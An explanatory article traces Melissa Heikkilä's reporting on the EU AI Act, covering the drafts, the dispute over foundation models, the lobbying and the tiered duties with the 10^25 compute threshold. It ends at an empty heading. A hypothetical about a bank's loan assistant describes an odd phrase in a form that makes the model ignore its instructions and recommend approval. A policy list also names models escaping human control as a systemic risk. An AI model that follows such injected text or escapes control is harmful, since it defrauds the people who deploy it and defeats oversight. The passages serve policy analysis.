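# Melissa Heikkilä's reporting on the EU AI Act, 2022 to 2024

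## Heikkilä and the draft AI Act, 2021 to early 2023

Melissa Heikkilä is a technology journalist who followed the European Union's AI Act from its first leaked draft in 2021 to the European Parliament's vote in March 2024. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and sets rules for artificial intelligence according to the risk each use poses to people. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call it the world's first omnibus AI regulation, meaning that one law covers AI across the whole economy. Most of Heikkilä's coverage appeared in MIT Technology Review, an American magazine, and much of it in The Algorithm, its weekly AI newsletter.

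Heikkilä came to MIT Technology Review from POLITICO, where she covered AI policy in London and Brussels, according to her speaker biography for Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki. Her biography for SXSW London, another conference, dates the move to May 2022 and lists earlier jobs at The Economist and the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. It also lists the magazine as her current employer, but she has since moved to the Financial Times, where she reports on AI.

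Heikkilä began covering the Act at POLITICO. In The Algorithm in March 2024, she wrote that she had been the first reporter to get an early draft of the law, in 2021. That draft leaked on 13 April 2021, eight days before the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its official proposal. Reports from that week mostly fit her account. Verdict, a business technology site, credited POLITICO with breaking the news, and Techzine's *Europe plans strict rules for artificial intelligence* relied on the draft that POLITICO had seen. Biometric Update's *Draft EU rules would keep remote biometric identification under government thumb*, however, drew on a copy that Bloomberg had published. POLITICO probably reported the draft's contents before Bloomberg posted the full text. Verdict credited POLITICO as an outlet, though, so the claim that Heikkilä personally was first rests on her own word.

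The leaked text already broadly resembled the later law. It singled out AI that manipulates people's behaviour and AI for social scoring, and set fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global turnover. Techzine noted that the percentage matched the ceiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Some members of the European Parliament immediately complained to the press that the draft did not entirely ban facial recognition in public spaces. By the time the Commission published the proposal, the top fine had risen to €30 million or 6%.

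### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. The law would ban uses at the highest level, unacceptable risk, and the standard example is a public authority that scores citizens on their trustworthiness. A company could sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, only if it met strict requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems would carry a duty of openness, so a chatbot's operator would have to tell people that they are talking to a machine. All other uses were minimal risk and carried no new duties. The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance* gives the spam filter as an example.

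Kaminski and Selbst trace this design to European product safety law, which requires a manufacturer to check a product against set requirements before selling it and to keep the paperwork to prove it. The Commission applied the same approach to software. *The EU AI Act* (2022), an explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, described the Act as aimed mainly at AI in the public sector and law enforcement, and referred readers to other EU laws for the big online platforms.

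The Commission proposes EU laws, but passing them is up to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states' governments. Each prepares its own amended version of the text. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission, in talks called the trilogue, to agree on a single text that Parliament and Council must each approve. The talks are held behind closed doors. *Luca Bertuzzi on the EU AI Act political deal and what's next*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the process "fairly opaque" and credits Bertuzzi, then at the Brussels outlet Euractiv, with giving outsiders a view of it. The Council settled its version of the AI Act in December 2022 and Parliament settled its own in June 2023, so everything Heikkilä wrote about the law up to early 2023 concerned an unfinished text.

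### The May 2022 guide

Heikkilä's first long article on the Act for MIT Technology Review, *A quick guide to the most important AI law* (Heikkilä, 2022), came out on 13 May 2022, the month she joined. She called the Act "the mother of all AI laws" and presented it as a response to harms that had already happened, including wrongful arrests, incorrect student grades and financial ruin. She stressed that women, marginalised groups and people of colour were often harmed most by AI's errors. She described the bill as "hugely ambitious" and gave exam grading, recruitment and help for judges as examples of high-risk uses. The bill would restrict police use of facial recognition in public places, she wrote, but some parliamentarians and governments, including Germany's, wanted a full ban or a moratorium covering private companies too. San Francisco and Virginia had already introduced limits, but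 a European ban would apply to 27 countries and some 447 million people.

On the same day, the technology site Dataconomy published *The EU AI Act* (Gülen, 2022), which follows Heikkilä's guide closely without crediting her. It repeats the guide's opening point for point, down to the population figure, so the rest probably tracks her argument too. The paraphrase is loose, though, and says the bill would ban police use of facial recognition where Heikkilä wrote that it would restrict it. Even so, the article gives a fair idea of what a well-informed reporter expected in the spring of 2022. A final text was at least a year away, and companies would have several more years before they had to comply. That timeline might prove optimistic, since the GDPR had taken more than four years to negotiate. Companies that broke the rules would face fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual sales.

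Gülen's account also covers the main objections of the time, which concerned feasibility. The first draft required data sets without errors and systems that humans could fully understand. Nobody could promise that a large data set had no errors, and the designers of neural networks often cannot explain why a network reaches a particular result. Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI and chaired a committee advising the White House on AI, said companies felt they could not comply with the rules as drafted. The Commission replied that the strict requirements would apply to only 5 to 15% of AI applications. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and one of the two who steered the bill through it, similarly promised the industry that most AI would face very little regulation.

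That estimate assumes someone can sort applications by use and count the risky ones. General-purpose models, which can serve almost any use, do not appear in the opening of Heikkilä's guide or anywhere in Gülen's retelling. In January 2023, a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog said that the EU had been "quietly" preparing rules for large generative models since the spring of 2022, and that hardly anyone had noticed.

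### Why one model with many uses did not fit

Under the Commission's draft, whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its "intended purpose", defined as the use the provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This works well for a product with one use. A company that sells an exam-grading program knows the program will grade exams, can test it for that, and can take responsibility for the results.

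Suppose instead that a developer trains a large language model on text from the internet and sells access to it. The model drafts emails, translates and answers questions. None of these is on the 2021 proposal's list of high-risk uses, so the developer has no high-risk duties. A second company buys access and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Because recruitment is on the list, the second company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It has to show that its data are sound, document how the tool works and put it through a conformity assessment, the formal check before sale.

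The tool turns out to mark down applicants with career gaps, which disadvantages women who took parental leave. The pattern most likely comes from the text the developer used to train the model. The second company never saw that text and cannot retrain the model. It can test the tool's rankings, adjust its own instructions to the model, or withdraw the product, but it cannot fix the cause. The developer could fix it, but has no legal duty to. An employer who buys the tool is even further from the cause.

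Putting every duty on the developer creates a different problem, because a developer cannot test a model against every use a customer may later think of. A rule that treated the model as high-risk because one customer screens job applicants with it would also burden a customer who uses it to summarise meetings. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, traces the mismatch to the Act's original structure, which held the provider of a system for a specific context mainly responsible. Lawmakers later added separate rules for the models themselves.

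The Council made the first serious attempt to fix the draft. France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, proposed text on general-purpose AI that May, and the member states agreed on their common position on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their version defined general-purpose AI by its ability to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation or question answering, in many contexts and inside many other systems. If such a system could be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one, its developer would have to meet high-risk requirements, but the Commission would first have to specify in later legislation how those requirements should apply. Developers who in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions would be exempt.

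In the hiring example, a line in the terms of use saying "not for recruitment" might have shifted the burden back to the company with the CV tool. The Council denied the exemption to developers with good reason to expect misuse, but regulators would have had to prove what a developer expected.

### "Your favorite AI tools"

Heikkilä took up the subject on 10 January 2023, in MIT Technology Review's *The EU wants to regulate your favorite AI tools* (2023). Two other outlets summarised the piece within days. PetaPixel's *EU Plans to Regulate AI Image Generators* (2023), written for photographers, reported from it that the Act would force makers of image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion to be more open about how they built their models. It also reported that companies selling or using AI in the EU would have to comply or risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

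The most useful part of her reporting, as PetaPixel relays it, is an interview with Alex Engler, who studied AI governance at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Engler said that two problems with generative models call for "very different policy solutions". The first is harmful output, such as hate speech or non-consensual pornography, and the second is bias that appears when companies use the models in hiring or to review legal documents. For the first, Engler wanted limits on what the models can produce and monitoring of their output, which a developer can do alone. The second, like the CV tool, requires action from both the developer and the company downstream. Heikkilä reported this distinction to general readers months before most of the political argument over it.

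Her forecast for the law's timing is harder to establish. PetaPixel said that the EU expected to pass the law "this spring". A day later, Leow (2023), in *European Union To Start Moderating AI Generators With New Laws This Year*, gave the second half of 2023. Leow credited both PetaPixel and MIT Technology Review and could have repeated the spring date, so the different date suggests that it came from Heikkilä's own text. The later date is also more plausible because Parliament had no position in January 2023 and the trilogue could not start without one, which made a law by spring close to impossible.

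### The argument over ChatGPT, January to April 2023

ChatGPT's popularity turned a drafting problem into a public dispute. By March 2023, nearly two years after the Commission's proposal, *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) was presenting Europe to Fortune's readers as a case study in how hard it is to regulate something that changes so fast. Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. Now Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the co-rapporteurs leading Parliament's work on the bill, proposed to classify as high-risk any system that could produce complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all" (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Byte by byte*, 2023).

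Industry groups and their allies made the same point more forcefully. The Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU Is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) called the idea a "sloppy addition" that would burden chatbots with conformity assessments and documentation despite their low risk. The think tank was right about the category itself. The Act was supposed to rank uses by the harm they can do, but a category for complex text ranks a capability, so it would group a program for writing birthday poems with one for sentencing advice. The wider claim, that the Act would hold back European companies, had weaker support. PetaPixel cited a survey presented to the European AI Forum in December 2022, in which 73% of respondents expected the law to make Europe's AI firms less competitive. The survey measured the fears of people in and around the industry about an unfinished text. In *Next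 steps for the EU's AI Act*, researchers at VTT, Finland's state research centre, raised the more specific concern that duties on general-purpose AI would also fall on developers of open-source software. They asked lawmakers to keep the Council's exemption for research and non-professional use.

In April 2023, by contrast, a group of prominent AI researchers asked the EU to extend the law expressly to tools like ChatGPT, arguing that this could "set the regulatory tone" for other countries, as motoring.co.za's *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023) reported. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on automated decisions, backed similar proposals from international experts. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch said that the companies behind these systems must not be able to avoid responsibility for how others use them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which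 campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses the large technology firms of having tried to do this by pushing intensely to place the duties on "downstream deployers", the businesses that put a model to use.

Both groups are campaigners, and their account of the companies' motives is hostile, but the hiring example supports their practical point that a law covering just the downstream company leaves out the only party able to retrain the model. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) reported the companies' lobbying in Time on 21 April 2023, two months before Parliament settled its position.

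## The dispute over foundation models, June to December 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary of the procedure, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Members had dropped the idea from March of treating every ChatGPT-like system as high-risk. Instead they wrote a new article, 28b, with duties for providers of foundation models. The term comes from a Stanford University paper and means models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) points out that the duties applied to every foundation model, whatever the risk of its eventual use.

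Before release, a provider would have to assess how its model could affect health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and reduce the problems it found. Providers of generative models would also have to label the output as machine-made and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, Meyer (2023) called the summary "a potentially tall order" for companies that had scraped the internet indiscriminately. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Stanford researchers checked existing models against Parliament's text and found that most providers fell short, with many scoring especially badly on copyrighted data and energy use. Some campaigners still thought the text was too weak. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said that Parliament covered foundation models only "to a limited extent".

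### From tiers to deadlock

Trilogue negotiations opened on the evening of Parliament's vote. Spain, which held the Council presidency from July and so negotiated for the member states, had to reconcile the duties Parliament wanted to impose on foundation models with the governments' text of December 2022, which left most of the detail for later. By October the negotiators were discussing a tiered system with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules, and after the trilogue meeting of 24 October a deal seemed close.

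Under Spain's draft of 5 November, all providers would have to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks (risks to society at large) and undergo audits. *Digital Transformation Newsletter December 2023* (2023), from the international law firm Hogan Lovells, describes these audits as regular checks by independent outsiders. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The criteria for that tier were still unsettled. The Council wanted the Commission to define them within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

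The talks broke down on 10 November, at a meeting of the Council's technical committee on telecommunications. France and Germany, with Italy's support, opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives left two hours early because they saw nothing more to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven date the meeting to 9 November, but Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told the IAPP the following week that he and his colleagues had walked out on the Friday, which was the 10th. Zenner said that at that moment he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%", but by the following Wednesday his estimate was back to 50%.

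Dragoș Tudorache, the co-rapporteur, called foundation models the "most difficult" of three open questions. The others were police use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, and how to divide enforcement between national and EU authorities. He wanted to settle all three in parallel, so a deadlock over models held up the whole law.

On Saturday 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated their position in writing, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. Their *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) is a non-paper, a document that governments use to set out a view without making a formal proposal. It called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a public description of a model's capabilities and limits. The governments suggested that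 a card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points.

A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but could introduce them later, after an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches. The three governments also rejected dividing foundation models into two tiers.

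The Commission offered a compromise the next day. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", asked every provider for a model card and kept a second tier for models with systemic risk. The Commission proposed to measure that risk by computing power at first. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the text did not mention sanctions.

Parliament rejected self-regulation. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reported that one member told Politico the three-country paper was "a declaration of war". Voss's refusal is more telling, because in March he had criticised Parliament's own plan as too broad. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a post in which Voss wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament was asking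 for. "We cannot close our eyes to the risks," he added. According to Digital Watch (2023), which tracks digital policy, Parliament would accept codes of practice only in addition to binding transparency duties for all foundation models.

Neither side could pass the law alone. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told GZERO Media that the three states could form a blocking minority in the Council. Strictly, they would have needed a fourth government, because the EU treaties require at least four, representing more than 35% of the population. The three had nearly half the EU's population between them, so even a small ally would have been enough. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress. The question was still open when the last planned trilogue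 began on 6 December.

### Should the law regulate the engine?

Arthur Mensch, who runs the Paris start-up Mistral AI, made the best-known case against rules for models in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November. Mensch wrote that foundation models are the engine behind some AI applications, and that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that governments ban malware rather than regulate the programming language C, which criminals can use to write it.

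The argument fits the Act's original focus on uses. There was also a practical concern about cost. Mistral had about twenty employees, and Parliament's June text would have required it to assess its models' effects on democracy and the environment before it knew who its customers were. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, warned that imposing every duty in full on every provider could entrench the leading firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. France and Germany had a direct interest in that competition. France's Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had just announced $500 million in funding.

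A procedural objection also came from outside the industry. CEPS (2023), another Brussels think tank, complained that negotiators were adding entirely new provisions during the trilogue, "when evidence-based, participatory policymaking becomes impossible". The Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not covered any of these provisions. More than a year earlier, the CEPS writer and Alex Engler, the Brookings researcher whom Heikkilä interviewed in January 2023, had proposed voluntary codes for general-purpose AI.

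Opponents repeated that downstream companies cannot fix a model they did not make. Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the three-country plan moved the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies downstream. He also asked how a rule could be mandatory "if there is no enforcement or sanction mechanism". AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the law would be "a historic failure".

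Suppose a bank licenses a model from a developer and builds a loan assistant on it. Applicants describe their finances, and the assistant recommends a decision. Judging creditworthiness was already on the list of high-risk uses, so the bank has to test and document the assistant whichever side wins the argument about models. If the bank then lets the assistant reject people with no human check, the bank's decision causes the harm. A rule for the model's developer would not have prevented it, so Mensch's argument holds in this case.

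An applicant might find that an odd phrase in the form makes the model ignore its instructions and recommend approval. The weakness would come from how the developer trained the model, and other products built on the same model would probably share it. The bank could block that phrase, but not variants it hasn't discovered, and it could not retrain the model. The developer could have looked for such weaknesses once, on behalf of all its customers. The comparison with C fails here because a C program does what its programmers wrote, whereas the bank's programmers did not write the behaviour that went wrong. The EU also regulates some engines before anyone uses them. Makers of engines for diggers and other construction machines must get emissions approval before they sell them.

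Under the three-country plan, the bank would get a model card. If the developer had found the weakness and reported it, the bank could choose another supplier or add safeguards, which is a real benefit. If the developer left it out, a company that noticed could report the omission and the governance body could make the suspicion public, but nobody could fine the developer. Even the later sanctions would apply only to breaches of transparency, so a developer that disclosed the weakness and sold the model anyway would face no sanction. Bareis overstated his case when he wrote that there would be no external check, but he was right that the check carried no penalty.

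Spain's tiers would have helped the bank only if it had licensed one of the most powerful models, which independent auditors would have examined. The developer of a smaller model would have owed little more than documentation, much as under the model-card plan, but with legal force. That weakens the governments' argument about competition, since the heavy duties would have fallen mainly on American companies. Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably objected because they hoped to grow into the top tier and, with the criteria unsettled, could not tell how soon they would reach it. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued, much as the loan example suggests, that some risks arise in use and others earlier, so developers need rules that do not crush smaller challengers.

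### The lobbying

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, told a conference in New York while in office that "we need more regulation", even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. By the summer of 2023 he had advised Mistral since its founding and was in charge of its EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion piece by Corporate Europe Observatory. He now wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European large language models.

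O also initiated an open letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, and 150 European companies signed it. The companies wrote that developers would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. *EU AI Act* (2023), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quotes their warning that innovative companies could move abroad and investors could pull out of European AI. These were predictions by businesses with money at stake. The American companies Apple and Google were among the signatories of a later letter supporting the three-country paper.

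The two start-ups had easy access to ministers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counts twelve meetings from June to November 2023 between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In France, President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he could "say something one week" and hear the state announce it the next.

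Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, chose its figures to make a case, but it drew them from official registers, so others can check them. By mid-October 2023, members of Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials had held 97, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The group later put the corporate share of the Commission's meetings for all of 2023 at 78%, lower than the 87% its first count implies.

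The figures show who got meetings, but they are weak evidence of influence. Parliament held 225 of its 277 meetings before the June vote, and members still adopted duties for foundation models, though milder ones than in March. The lobbying papers are better evidence. In March 2023 Microsoft had urged the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and Aleph Alpha made the same argument to the German government. In their November paper, the three governments wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". This similarity proves little by itself, because the Commission's 2021 proposal rested on the same idea.

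In TechCrunch's *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI rules* (2023), Mistral denied that it was trying to block the law. It said that it wanted a law about product safety, and that the Act was turning into a convoluted bureaucracy that would put European start-ups at a disadvantage. The denial is consistent with Mensch's public argument, although the campaign against model rules nearly sank the whole Act. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* later did more damage to the case for European independence by reporting that Mistral had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied. The two companies announced the deal in February 2024, with a €15 million investment from Microsoft. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

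### What Heikkilä wrote about it

Heikkilä's own account of the lobbying was brief. In *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act*, published in The Algorithm on 11 December, Heikkilä (2023) wrote that the deal had come "after months of lobbying and political arm-wrestling" and nearly 40 hours of final talks. She did not name any company or government involved, and the newsletter gave two paragraphs to Google's new Gemini model. She referred readers to her colleague Tate Ryan-Mosley, the magazine's senior tech policy reporter, for an explanation of why agreement was so hard.

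Ryan-Mosley had written about this in The Technocrat, the magazine's weekly newsletter on tech policy, just before the negotiators reached their deal. Williams (2023), in *Why the EU AI Act was so hard to agree on*, summarised the article in The Download, the magazine's daily newsletter, as an account of the law's main sticking points. Ryan-Mosley's article on Parliament's June vote, *Five Big Takeaways From Europe's AI Act*, is easy to confuse with Heikkilä's December article because the titles are so similar.

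Heikkilä returned to the dispute in April 2024, describing "flip-flopping by some of Europe's largest economies". The description is fair, especially of France, which led the opposition to duties for general-purpose AI eighteen months after proposing them. But readers who followed the Act only through her newsletter would have learned little about the three-country paper or Mistral's part in the dispute.

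Her reporting on the models themselves was more relevant to the dispute. The paper *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* cites her 2023 coverage alongside a study of 14 large language models that found many gave biased answers to sensitive political questions. A company that builds on such a model inherits the bias and can only partly correct it.

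## The December 2023 deal and its rules for general-purpose models

The last trilogue opened on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and produced a deal late on Friday 8 December. Heikkilä's figure of nearly 40 hours of talks is slightly above most other counts. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), from Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the bill, gave 37 hours, and a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2023) gave "more than 33". The negotiators seem to have settled the rules for general-purpose models fairly early. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported after more than 20 hours of talks that the dispute over systems like ChatGPT looked resolved. According to TribLive, the trickiest point was live facial recognition.

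The deal's rules for models were close to the compromise the Commission had offered in November. They imposed binding duties, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to prevent, on every provider of a general-purpose model (the law's new name for a foundation model). Providers of the most powerful models would have extra duties.

### Heikkilä's explainer

In her 11 December explainer, *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act*, Heikkilä welcomed the law for bringing rules and enforcement to "a hugely influential sector that is currently a Wild West".

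Her first takeaway was that the Act would bring binding rules on transparency and ethics. She argued that companies can withdraw their own promises. They often cut their responsible-AI teams first in layoffs, and OpenAI, which started as an open research lab, closed off its research to protect its competitive advantage. The Act would require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, label deepfakes and make AI-generated media detectable. Heikkilä said this went further than leading AI companies' voluntary commitment to the White House to develop tools such as watermarking.

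She was right about the legal difference, but "ethics" overstates what her examples require. Nearly all of them require a company to disclose something, and a chatbot that discloses it is a machine can still give bad advice. The exception is a duty to assess how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights. Heikkilä wrote that this duty would apply to all organisations offering essential services, such as banks and insurers. Among banks and insurers, the final Act applies it only to those that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

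Her second takeaway was that "AI companies still have a lot of wiggle room". She wrote that ChatGPT had forced lawmakers to deal with foundation models, and that they had argued intensely over which models to regulate and whether regulation would kill innovation. She returned to the subject on 5 January 2024 in *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?*, an MIT Technology Review article with Tate Ryan-Mosley and Zeyi Yang that Boston Global Forum (2024) reposted. One gap the article identifies is that companies would assess for themselves whether their models were powerful enough for the stricter rules.

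### What the two tiers require

The bank in the earlier example builds its loan assistant on a model it licenses. If that model is in the lower tier, its developer must document how it works and give certain information to regulators and to customers like the bank. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The bank therefore learns what the developer knows about the model's limits, but the developer has no duty to search for the odd phrase that makes the assistant approve every loan.

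In the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers: cyberattacks, chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, models that escape human control, manipulation of people and harm to their fundamental rights. A trick that gets loans approved is fraud on a much smaller scale, so the developer may or may not find it while testing for these dangers.

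The rules for both tiers are weaker than those in earlier drafts. Parliament's June text would have required a risk assessment for every foundation model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* reported that the deal kept this requirement for all general-purpose systems, but the final Act applies it only to the upper tier. Spain's November draft would have had independent auditors evaluate the most powerful models, whereas the Act leaves the evaluation to the provider.

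Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are also exempt from preparing documentation for regulators and customers, on the reasoning that anyone can inspect the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because nobody can tell from the weights whose books were used in training. The exemption doesn't cover models in the upper tier, so developers of very powerful models must do safety testing even if they release them openly.

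### Working out the threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate of the total is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Making a prediction for each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to correct each parameter takes roughly four more.

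Meta has published both figures for its Llama models. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is 63% of the threshold, so the model falls in the lower tier. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and had about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the threshold. The smaller model would also have crossed it if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, but nothing suggests that it would have become dangerous at that point.

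Computing power is useful as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a rough guide to danger. CERRE warned in 2025 that it may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as developers get better at fine-tuning, building small specialised models and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. The Act's recitals already partly address this by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

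The rules are looser for companies that adapt someone else's model. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, such a company counts as a provider itself only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. A bank that fine-tuned the model on its own loan files would use a tiny fraction of that, so it wouldn't count as a provider even if the result behaved quite differently.

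### Testing the "wiggle room"

Heikkilä's point about self-assessment was a good one in December 2023, because outsiders could not calculate whether the models that mattered most met the threshold. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, and Google had not disclosed the figure for Gemini. Experts told Verdict that only GPT-4 met the threshold, while the Center for AI Safety also named Gemini.

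A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* mentions the size of the data set and the number of registered users among the relevant facts. A company that did not report its computing power would therefore be taking a risk, if the Commission had the staff and the powers to check.

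Vague wording gave companies further latitude but also made it harder to know how to comply. CSET's *The Finalized EU AI Act*, from a Georgetown University research centre, noted in August 2024 that many provisions still needed further specification. A year later TechRepublic reported that providers were struggling with this. For example, the training summary has to be "sufficiently detailed". A provider that writes too little may break the law, and one that writes too much may reveal trade secrets or invite copyright claims. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out how much detail is enough, so the uncertainty probably hurts small providers more.

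"Wiggle room" is fairest for the lower tier, where a developer can meet every duty on paper without having tested whether its model is safe.

### Too weak or too heavy?

A week before the deal, Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's centre for research on foundation models, listed groups that wanted binding requirements on these models, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The deal included binding requirements, but it demanded much less of ordinary models than Parliament had proposed. DataEthics' *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* praised the law overall but, like Heikkilä, expressed unease about self-assessment. It called it unfortunate that developers decide for themselves whether the strict rules for high-risk systems apply.

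Three days after the deal, President Macron told the Financial Times that he was worried the law would hamper innovation, and he again gave Mistral as his example. Mistral was a poor example at the time, though his worry makes more sense for the company it hoped to become. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for Spain, said that Mistral would probably not have to meet the controls on general-purpose AI for now, because it was still in its research and development phase. That reason is odd, since other companies were already building products on Mistral's technology. A better reason is that Mistral released its models openly and nobody was placing it above the threshold, so it would have needed only a copyright policy and a training summary. The law did not deter Mistral's investors either. They put in about €400 million in the week of the deal, although they had presumably decided before they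 saw the terms.

The Danish Chamber of Commerce complained that documentation would hit small and medium-sized firms particularly hard. The complaint is more convincing for high-risk systems, where a small company may have to do all the paperwork itself, than for general-purpose models. France had proposed rules for general-purpose AI in May 2022, although Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, claimed that lawmakers had added foundation models "at the last minute".

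### The code of practice and a year without penalties

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, but only for new models. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, providers of older models have until 2027 to comply. The older models include GPT-4, which did much to start the argument.

The Commission had published a code of practice a few weeks earlier explaining how to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first signatories, as were Mistral and Aleph Alpha, despite their earlier opposition. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.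 Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that it would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel in the meantime. The panel probably helped little, because the Commission said in July 2026 that the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting. Much also depended on companies' goodwill that year. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

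### Enforcement since August 2026

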